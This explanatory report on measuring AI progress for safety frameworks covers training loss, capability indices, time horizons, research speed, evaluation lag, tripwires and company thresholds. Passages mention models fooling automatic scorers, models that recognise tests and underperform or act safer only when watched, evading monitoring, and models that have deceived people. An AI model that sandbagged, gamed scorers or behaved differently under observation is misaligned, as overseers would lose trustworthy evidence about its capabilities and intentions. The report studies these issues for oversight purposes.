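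### What loss leaves out

Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, because it comes after pretraining. The comparison of OpenAI's models in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) shows how much this matters. Anthropic's capability index combines results from many tests, and higher scores are better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
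| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. A training loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 at almost the same loss.

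Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Over the same period, OpenAI's scores on a public index compiled by Epoch AI rose from 126 to 152. From April 2024, the best score from any company grew almost twice as fast as before. An official who watched only OpenAI's loss would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped.

Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the loss by changing how they arrange training or format the test. He argues that a limit on the loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to gain capability. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), he also warns that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods, which could build up an overhang of capability that would appear quickly once the limit was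 lifted.

To estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on training loss, Ivanov fitted Epoch AI's score as a linear function of loss and release date for 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. Overall, the best models with published weights were gaining 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would continue (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

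If the result carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov does not assume, a limit on loss would at most halve the pace. The true effect could well be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. But even halving the pace would help a slow feedback loop, because the loop could tolerate roughly twice the lag.

### Time horizons

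The obvious alternative is to measure what models can do. METR's best-known measure of this is the time horizon. METR researcher David Rein discussed it in the AXRP podcast episode *47* (2026), using the example of Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model with a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means the model would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long. The model itself may take much more or much less time.

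To find the horizon, METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times people on them or estimates how long they would take. It then has the model attempt every task. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the time that a person needs and β sets how sharply success falls off. When *t* equals *h* the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

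A model that succeeds only half the time is too unreliable for most work. The 80% horizon is h ÷ 4^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. If β is 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of about one hour. The relevant success rate depends on the danger. An attacker who can try a hundred times needs a much lower success rate than a company that wants a model to do its accounting.

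A time horizon is measured in hours and has tended to grow exponentially, so a company can put the horizon's doubling time directly into the formula for the safety buffer. This is a practical advantage for feedback control, but the company still has to decide how many hours are dangerous.

The measure can overstate how useful a model is. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of solutions by recent AI agents that passed the automatic checks of a well-known programming test. The people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of them. The tasks also have to get longer as models improve, which makes timing people on them slow and expensive. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

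### Combined indices

A single test distinguishes models only within a certain range. Two weak models may both score zero, and two strong ones may both score nearly 100%, even if they differ greatly. Ho and colleagues deal with this by joining many tests into one scale. Their method gives every model a capability *C* and every test a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and looks for the values that best fit

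expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test and a new model only a hard one. Their scores are not directly comparable, but if a third model has taken both tests, its results show how much harder the hard test is. With enough such links, the method can rank models that have no test in common.

The units of Epoch AI's capability index are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a ten-point gain does not directly indicate how much more dangerous a model is. The scores are also somewhat noisy. In December 2025 Gemini 3 Pro led with 154 points and GPT-5.2 had 152, but their confidence intervals (151.5 to 158.4 and 149 to 157) overlapped so much that either could have been the better model.

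Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method for its own index, the one Kaplan used. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes, the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. For the four OpenAI models in the table above, the largest difference between the two indices is just over two points. The difference is probably larger for newer models, which often can't be told apart without the internal tests.

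Anthropic can also score models long before outsiders can. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan's charts included three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. A regulator relying on an index of only public models would therefore have had an outdated picture of the frontier.

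An average can hide differences between skills. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration and found one in three of its four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. A company that wanted a high score could exploit this by training on tasks that resemble the tests, while one that wanted to stay below a limit could put little effort into elicitation, the work of bringing out everything a model can do.

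### Research speed

Compute, loss and test scores describe a particular model, while the speed of research affects every model that follows. Faster research would shorten the doubling time on which a company's tripwires depend. Research speed is therefore potentially the most useful early warning, though it is also the hardest of the four to measure.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measures in September 2026:

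- the share of AI research and development that AI itself performs;
- how well people can oversee AI agents on the company's systems and intervene in what they do;
- how the company divides its compute among different uses.

Anthropic published its current values for these measures and said it expected them to shift if companies agreed to slow down. It also planned to let evaluators embedded in the company track the same measures.

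The share of research work done by AI can mislead as a measure of research speed. If AI does 90% of the work instantly, people still have to do the other 10%, so research can go at most ten times as fast. At 99%, the limit is a hundred times. A rise from 90% to 99% looks small on a chart, but it raises the maximum speed tenfold. The share can also overstate the speedup, because AI may be doing work that nobody would otherwise have done.

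Counting output is similarly misleading, because the amount of code can grow much faster than productivity. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July 2026 that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

Asking researchers how much faster they work with AI is easy, but people judge this badly. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, with AI tools allowed for some tasks and not for others. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed that it was making them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's models, but the programmers' misjudgment is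 a more lasting reason to be cautious about self-reports.

Anthropic nevertheless relied partly on a staff survey when it argued in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR objected too that research could speed up substantially well before AI automates all of it. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, and asked for indicators that would give earlier warning.

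For its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal evidence on how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. Anthropic then redacted most of the best evidence. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were significantly uncertain about how to combine it, so greater access did not by itself produce a reliable number.

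Research speed could also be measured by its results. METR's researchers have checked whether discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms are coming faster, and have separated the human and AI contributions to a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Such records are open to anyone and hard to inflate. But discoveries lag behind the research that produces them, and AI companies usually keep their most valuable improvements secret.

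Compute allocation may be easier to check, since computers leave records of what they ran, but it is hard to decide which work counts as capability research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works if companies relabel their projects to avoid a limit. A company could label an experiment that improves a model's reasoning as product development, or even as safety research. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research, and they ignore activities that use little compute. If checking proved too difficult, they would drop some of the exemptions for safety and product work.

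### Reading the sensors together

Kaplan's answer to Pachocki was to track several measures at once, including overall capability and how much AI accelerates AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. Using several measures provides a backup if one fails. Differences between them can also show where progress is coming from, and therefore which intervention might slow it.

| Readings | Likely explanation | What to examine or restrict |
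|---|---|---|
| Compute steady, loss falling faster | Better pretraining methods | Pretraining research, since a compute threshold will miss the gain |
| Loss steady, test scores rising | Reinforcement learning, or more thinking time per question | The later stages of training and how people run the model |
| Loss falling, test scores steady | Tests that are too easy, or weak elicitation | The tests, before anyone relies on the scores |
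| Research speeding up, the rest steady | Faster progress in models not yet trained | The doubling time behind the safety buffer |

OpenAI's history shows two of these patterns. From 2023 to 2025 its training loss stayed almost level while scores rose, so a limit on pretraining would have targeted the wrong stage. In 2026 the loss began to fall quickly. Anthropic's compute disclosure fits the first row, since the company's models kept improving while most of them stayed below 10^26 operations.

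A company knows compute before a training run and loss during it, so it can forecast the finished model's capabilities and then check the forecast with tests. If tests repeatedly show more capability than forecast, the company needs a larger buffer. It can use research speed to judge whether the next forecast should assume a shorter doubling time.

Comparing training loss with test scores also makes both harder to game. A company that deliberately made its model worse at predicting text would still have to explain the model's high test scores, and one that tested its model half-heartedly would have to explain why a model with such a low training loss scored so poorly. This works only if someone outside the company can see all the measurements, because a company that chooses which ones to publish can publish only the reassuring ones.

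These four measures track how powerful AI is or how fast it is advancing, but not what a model is inclined to do with its abilities. Two models with the same loss and test scores could differ greatly in how willing they are to deceive users. Kaplan therefore also wants to track how well models can evade monitoring. Lorica similarly argues that progress in monitoring deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

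## How late and how inaccurate the measurements are

A measurement of what a model can do may be late, wrong or both, and the remedies differ. A company that knows how fast its models improve can use a late but accurate measurement to estimate what they can do now. This doesn't fix a measurement that was wrong to begin with, because the error carries over into the estimate.

Delay and inaccuracy both reduce the safety buffer, and both can be expressed in months. If a test understates capability by a factor *f*, and capability doubles every *d* months, the error is equivalent to a delay of *d* × log₂ *f* months. The example company from the earlier calculations has a lag of five months, a doubling time of four months and a tripwire at 42% of the danger level. If its tests detect only two-thirds of a model's capability, that adds the equivalent of another 2.3 months of delay, and the company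 has to lower the tripwire to 28%.

### Sources of delay

Estimating a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, usually takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first get access to the model and connect it to software that lets it use tools. They try it on a small set of practice tasks and fix failures unrelated to its ability. Then they run it six times on every task in the main set, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory these take a day, but equipment breaks and some tasks need repair. Finally, staff look for runs in which the model fooled the automatic scorer, and several people review the suspicious ones.

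METR also has too few staff to test everything. In May 2026, its list of recent models without an estimate included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and METR published an estimate for it on 8 May.

Building tests takes much longer than running them. METR introduced its time-horizon tasks in March 2025, revised them in January 2026 and added much longer tasks in November, so the first two versions each lasted about ten months. According to METR (2026), the January revision increased the total from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31.

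Outsiders' measurements come even later because companies use models internally before releasing them, and some models are never released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered an internal "Model 2" that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, then the company's strongest released model. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company did not plan to release it, so an evaluator who waited for release would never have tested it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

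Anthropic's August risk report came out on the 14th and covered events up to 15 July. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety framework. Just before a new report appears, the latest one therefore describes the company as it was four to seven months earlier. Outside review takes longer. METR's review of one part of the August report appeared on 20 October, 97 days after the cut-off (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

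Anthropic has shortened the gap between the end of evidence collection and the finished report, from 67 days for its 2025 pilot (20 August to 26 October; Anthropic, 2025) to 30 days for the August 2026 report. But if AI progress has doubled in speed since the pilot, as METR's evidence suggests, capability now grows about as much in 30 days as it used to in 67.

### A laboratory trial with novices

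Experiments with people are among the slowest measurements. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work that someone could misuse to make a dangerous virus. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Everyone worked without human guidance in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

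The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible both with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

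The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80% chance would take roughly 310 people in each group by the standard formula, four times the size of the trial. A trial that large would have been more accurate, but it would have cost far more and probably taken longer.

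Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and 69% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. "No significant difference" here means the models probably helped a little and were unlikely to have helped enormously.

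That conclusion applies to models available in summer 2025. Participants used Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others, and GPT-5 was available for the last two weeks. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. Claude Opus 4.6 was already out by then, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview seven weeks later. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

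Slow trials are more useful when they find danger than when they don't. If this trial had found that AI tripled the success rate, that would still be a reason to worry about later models, which are rarely less capable. A reassuring result applies only to the models tested and weaker ones. Some of the trial's findings may stay relevant for longer, though. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. High scores on written biology tests did not translate into comparable success in the lab, and higher scores on the same tests would not show that this gap had closed.

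The following table shows how much capability would grow during each delay.

| Delay | Length | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of time-horizon tests | 2 weeks | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| Risk report, from cut-off to publication | 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Outside review, from the same cut-off | 3.2 months | 1.7 times | 3 times |
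| Laboratory trial, from first session to publication | 7.8 months | 3.9 times | 15 times |
| Time between versions of the time-horizon tasks | 10 months | 5.7 times | 32 times |

### Tests that are too easy

METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is 6.5 times the lower, a difference of 2.7 doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models' horizons had been doubling about every four months. At that rate, the interval covers almost eleven months of progress. METR took a month to publish the estimate, so the error is a much bigger problem than the delay.

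The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. Suppose that all 31 of its long tasks took a person exactly eight hours. On METR's usual curve, with a typical steepness of 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 60% of them, or about 19. A model with a 32-hour horizon would complete 70%, or about 22. Doubling the horizon would therefore add only about three completed tasks, a difference that could be due to luck alone. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks.

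Adding longer tasks narrows the uncertainty, but it also changes earlier results. In the January revision, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The same revision raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered those of some versions of GPT-4 by 35% to 57%. Because old models scored lower and new ones higher, the trend became steeper. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the revision, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every three and a half months, compared with METR's earlier estimate of seven months. A company that sized its buffer by the published trend would have had to change the buffer because of new test questions, even if its own models had not changed.

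The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out fifteen months later and was obviously better. The tests show the trend over several years quite well, but they are much weaker at detecting changes over a few months, which a feedback loop needs to do.

When tests become too easy, companies rely on other evidence. Anthropic relied on a survey of only 16 staff for Claude Opus 4.6 because most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Harder tests are possible. For its November update, for example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, as Newsroom America reports. That test will probably stay hard for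 longer than most, but experts have to score every answer, so some of the accuracy comes with more delay.

### Incomplete elicitation and better tools

A test shows what a model can do with the tools, instructions and computing time that the tester provides. If the tester provides too little, the model looks weaker than it is, and the company has a smaller safety buffer than it thinks. A test can also make a model look stronger than it is, either because the model exploits flaws in the scoring or because test tasks are tidier than real work.

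The same post about METR's tests, *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, argues that much of the practical improvement during 2025 came from harnesses, programs such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that let a model edit files and run commands. It criticises METR for not testing models inside them. METR now lists both among the programs it chooses from, so the criticism is at least partly out of date. But these tools also improve after a test, which can let a model do more without being retrained, so a result from the release date gradually becomes an underestimate.

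Results also depend on how people use the models. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine. They may have missed some useful help, although people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. This pattern of use is realistic for measuring what untrained people achieved in 2025, but it makes the trial less informative about what more practised users could have done with the same models.

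### Models that recognise tests

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. It could perform below its ability in a capability test, or act more carefully than usual in a behaviour test. Either way, the result would not apply to the situations the developer cares about.

Anthropic's August report acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested "may be more prevalent than we believe", but argues that this only partly undermines the company's assessment. Mowshowitz expects it to do so more seriously, especially if a model really is dangerously misaligned. This seems right, because a model that behaves the same everywhere gives accurate results whether or not it recognises the test. The error is largest for dangerous models that behave well only when they recognise a test.

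The error caused by a model recognising a test is harder to correct than other measurement errors. Repeating a test reduces the effect of luck, and harder tasks deal with saturation, but a model that recognises a test once will probably recognise it again. Developers cannot tell from the scores how large this error is, so they cannot widen the buffer by a known amount.

### What existing designs assume

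Safety frameworks rarely state how much lag is acceptable, but their schedules and thresholds imply a limit. Developers that report every three to six months are assuming that capability won't grow too much between reports. Over six months, capability grows by a factor of 2.8 if it doubles every four months, and by a factor of eight if it doubles every two. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, Anthropic could keep growth between reports at a factor of 2.8 by reporting every three months, which its policy allows but does not require. A schedule tied to measured progress, such as a new report whenever capability has doubled, would adjust automatically, but it would need a quick measurement to trigger each report.

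Projecting an old result forward assumes that capabilities grow smoothly. Anthropic lists as another limitation of its report that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale." One example is its own Mythos Preview, which came two months after Opus 4.6 and which Mowshowitz describes as an improvement worth several release cycles.

Researchers used data up to April 2026 to forecast how long a task AI models could complete without writing out their reasoning. They expected this horizon to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The exact figure is uncertain because Astra solved nearly all the researchers' tasks, but even the bottom of their full range, eight minutes, is ahead of the forecast.

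It can be hard to tell a single jump from a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that Anthropic's public models could be read as showing one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including the company's internal models rules this out and shows faster progress. The distinction affects how a feedback loop should be designed, since a company can absorb a single jump with a larger buffer but also needs a shorter lag if the acceleration lasts.

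The size of the buffer is usually based on past trends, which have been a poor guide in 2026. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The post on METR's time horizons had predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but so far it has sped up.

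METR's interval is too wide to give the example company a usable buffer. If the company's doubling time of four months reflects the old pace and the lag is still five months, it needs a tripwire at 32% of the danger level if progress is now 1.3 times as fast, 18% if it is twice as fast, and 7% if it is three times as fast. A company that chose 32% to avoid stopping unnecessarily could end up at more than four times the danger level. One that chose 7% would have to respond almost four doublings early, which its executives would find hard to justify. Cutting the lag to two months would allow a tripwire at 35% even in the fastest case.

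The same uncertainty affects limits on the speed of research. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. An interval from 1.3 to 3 is consistent with both conclusions.

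### Two clocks and review debt

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest measuring the lag directly. For each new generation of models, a company would publish the time to build and the time to check. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to establish what the model can do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained. They avoid calling this the time to understand because understanding may never be complete, whereas a review can finish if someone defines its end in advance.

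Rosenbacke and colleagues intend the comparison between review time and training time as a warning. They set no safe ratio between the two because an adequate review could reasonably take longer than training. They are more concerned about what they call review debt, which builds up when a company trains or deploys a new model before anyone has properly assessed the important uncertainties, incidents and new capabilities of the last one. Under their proposal, each company would therefore also publish a rule stating which checks it must finish before its next major step.

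Anthropic's August report shows how such a debt could arise. METR's review of it, by Jurkovic and colleagues, appeared in October, after the company had already released Opus 5.5. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and used only the report, so the review would not count as a completed check under the proposal. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's two-month delay in understanding what its agents had done in 2026.

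They expect companies to manipulate both clocks. A company could start the building clock late, define the review so narrowly that it leaves out the difficult questions, or declare it finished when the reviewers still do not understand the model. They propose that an outside supervisor keep the clocks and the original records, but the company would keep them until such a supervisor exists. The completion rule may also let a company proceed by explicitly accepting an uncertainty instead of resolving it, so a company in a hurry could clear much of its debt without resolving the uncertainties.

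Accurate build and review times can look acceptable while a backlog of unreviewed models grows, because companies build several models at once. Suppose each model takes six months to build and three to review, but the company finishes a new one every two months. With one review team, the sixth model waits five months for its review to begin, and the company finishes four more models by the time that review ends. A second team would solve the problem, but the published build and review times don't show that one is needed. The company could reveal that need by also publishing the time between finished models.

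The clocks also don't measure how much each generation improves. Two companies could report taking six months to build a generation and three to check it, while one doubles its models' capability each time and the other increases it eightfold. The second company needs a much larger buffer or a much faster review, and only a measurement of capability would reveal that need.

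## Tripwires: thresholds with responses fixed in advance

If a company starts debating its response only after a worrying test result, the debate delays the response. A tripwire moves most of that debate earlier, before the company has a finished model that it might have to give up. It needs an indicator to watch, a level that triggers the response, the response itself, a deadline and a person who has to act.

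American bank regulation has a tripwire with all five parts. The indicator is a bank's tangible equity, roughly what its owners would have left if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts. The level is 2% of total assets. Once a bank falls that low, its federal regulator has 90 days to hand it to a receiver or conservator, or to document why something else would work better. AI companies' tripwires are usually vaguer, especially about deadlines.

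### If-then commitments

Most AI tripwires go back to work that Holden Karnofsky and METR did in 2023. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the company will delay release or development if it needs time to build them. Karnofsky discloses being married to Anthropic's president. One of the paper's examples, with the figures from its notes filled in, reads roughly as follows:

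- **If** a model can advise a malicious person who has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, so well that this person has more than a 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
- **then** the company may release the model only in forms from which a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.
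- **If the company cannot do this**, it may neither release nor even store the model until it can. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when warning signs appeared.

A tripwire commitment appeals to people who disagree about how soon the danger will come. Those who think it is near get protections soon, while sceptics expect to pay for little more than some tests. The commitment also gives a company's security staff a target to plan for.

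The indicator is the weak part, because nobody can run the experiment it describes. Companies use easier tests instead, such as written questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the dangerous capability, but passing doesn't show that a model has it. A second paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), therefore proposes pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. If a model passes that, no better test is available to show that it is safe, and the company should act as if the tripwire had fired. The laboratory trial with novices by Hong and colleagues comes close to a limit eval, and it took most of a year.

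Karnofsky suggested six capabilities.

| Candidate tripwire | Sketch of a limit eval |
|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on making a basic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty |
| Raising a moderately resourced state's weapons programme to the level of the best experts of 2023 | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need top experts |
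| Raising such a state's hacking to the level of the leading intelligence services | Experts of middling rank attack consenting organisations with the model's help |
| Finding or exploiting valuable software flaws much faster | Specialists use the model and count what they find |
| Making professional persuasion much cheaper | Persuasion experts try to beat the best known cost per changed vote |
| Automating or greatly speeding up AI research | Models attempt real research tasks, and developers watch for faster progress |

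To qualify, a capability had to pose a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. It also had to require protections that are hard to build, since a company can adopt easy ones right away. Fraud might not qualify, because banks would probably improve their defences after the first incidents. Karnofsky considered the case for the two hacking tripwires weaker than the case for some of the others.

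If-then commitments suit dangers that arrive as a few large catastrophes. For harm that builds up through many small incidents, Karnofsky thinks noticing problems and reacting to them may work better. Early commitments could include an escape clause for a company about to be overtaken by a less careful rival. This is realistic, but it lets the least careful developer decide when everyone's tripwires stop applying.

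Someone writing an if-then commitment in 2020 might have promised to pause if AI ever deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, points out that models have now done or nearly done such things, and argues that companies should pause as though they had made that promise. No company made it, and it is easy to pick a tripwire in hindsight. But the example shows that a warning sign can seem alarming in advance and ordinary by the time it appears, which is the main reason to write the response down early.

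### What the companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish safety frameworks built around thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems in a position to commit catastrophic sabotage, and automated research. For each threshold, the policy lists the responses Anthropic plans to make whatever its competitors do, and those it thinks the whole industry should make. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide responses that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

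The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement, with a "High" and a "Critical" level for each. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The three companies have similar thresholds for AI research but define them differently.

| Company | Threshold for AI research | Response |
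|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, strengthen security research and alignment tests, publish externally reviewed risk reports |
| OpenAI, High | Equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
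| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress speeds up substantially because of the model, or the model can automate any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | Stronger security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |

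Only OpenAI promises an outright halt, and only once progress is about five times as fast as in 2024. Anthropic's threshold, a doubled rate of progress, is much lower, but its response is much milder. Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two ordinary years of progress in one year. If an ordinary year multiplies effective compute (the combined effect of more computing power and better methods) by 9, a year at the doubled rate multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81. Effective compute then doubles in half the time, which is the same acceleration that took the example company in the earlier calculations to 2.4 times its danger level.

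Anthropic does commit to delaying development in two cases. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's are worse. The first case requires a significant lead, which the leading American companies rarely have. The second requires detailed knowledge of competitors' safety work. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies.

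The frameworks name people who must act. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and any resulting plans. If their main reason for going ahead is that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. All of these people belong to the company or its governing bodies, so the tripwire works only if they are willing to act on it.

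### Thresholds already reached

Companies have usually treated a threshold as reached once they could no longer rule out that a model had reached it. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its stronger protections against weapons misuse for Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model needed them. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology as a precaution in July 2025, and treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for hacking in February 2026. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" that come before its main ones. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached one for hacking and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached one for weapons. In these cases, the companies added safeguards and then released the models.

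Acting on doubt makes sense when tests are weak, but the protections also have to stay on. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report of the same name, says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and finding it led the company to revise its past assessment of the risk from known weapons.

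The research threshold has been harder to judge. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. It was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speedup in 2025, but believed that AI had been key to sustaining the faster pace since. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

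Anthropic's stock market filings then changed every week or so. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and wrote that it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". Its assessment dated the day before had found that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own. Zinner points out that these statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where research is heading.

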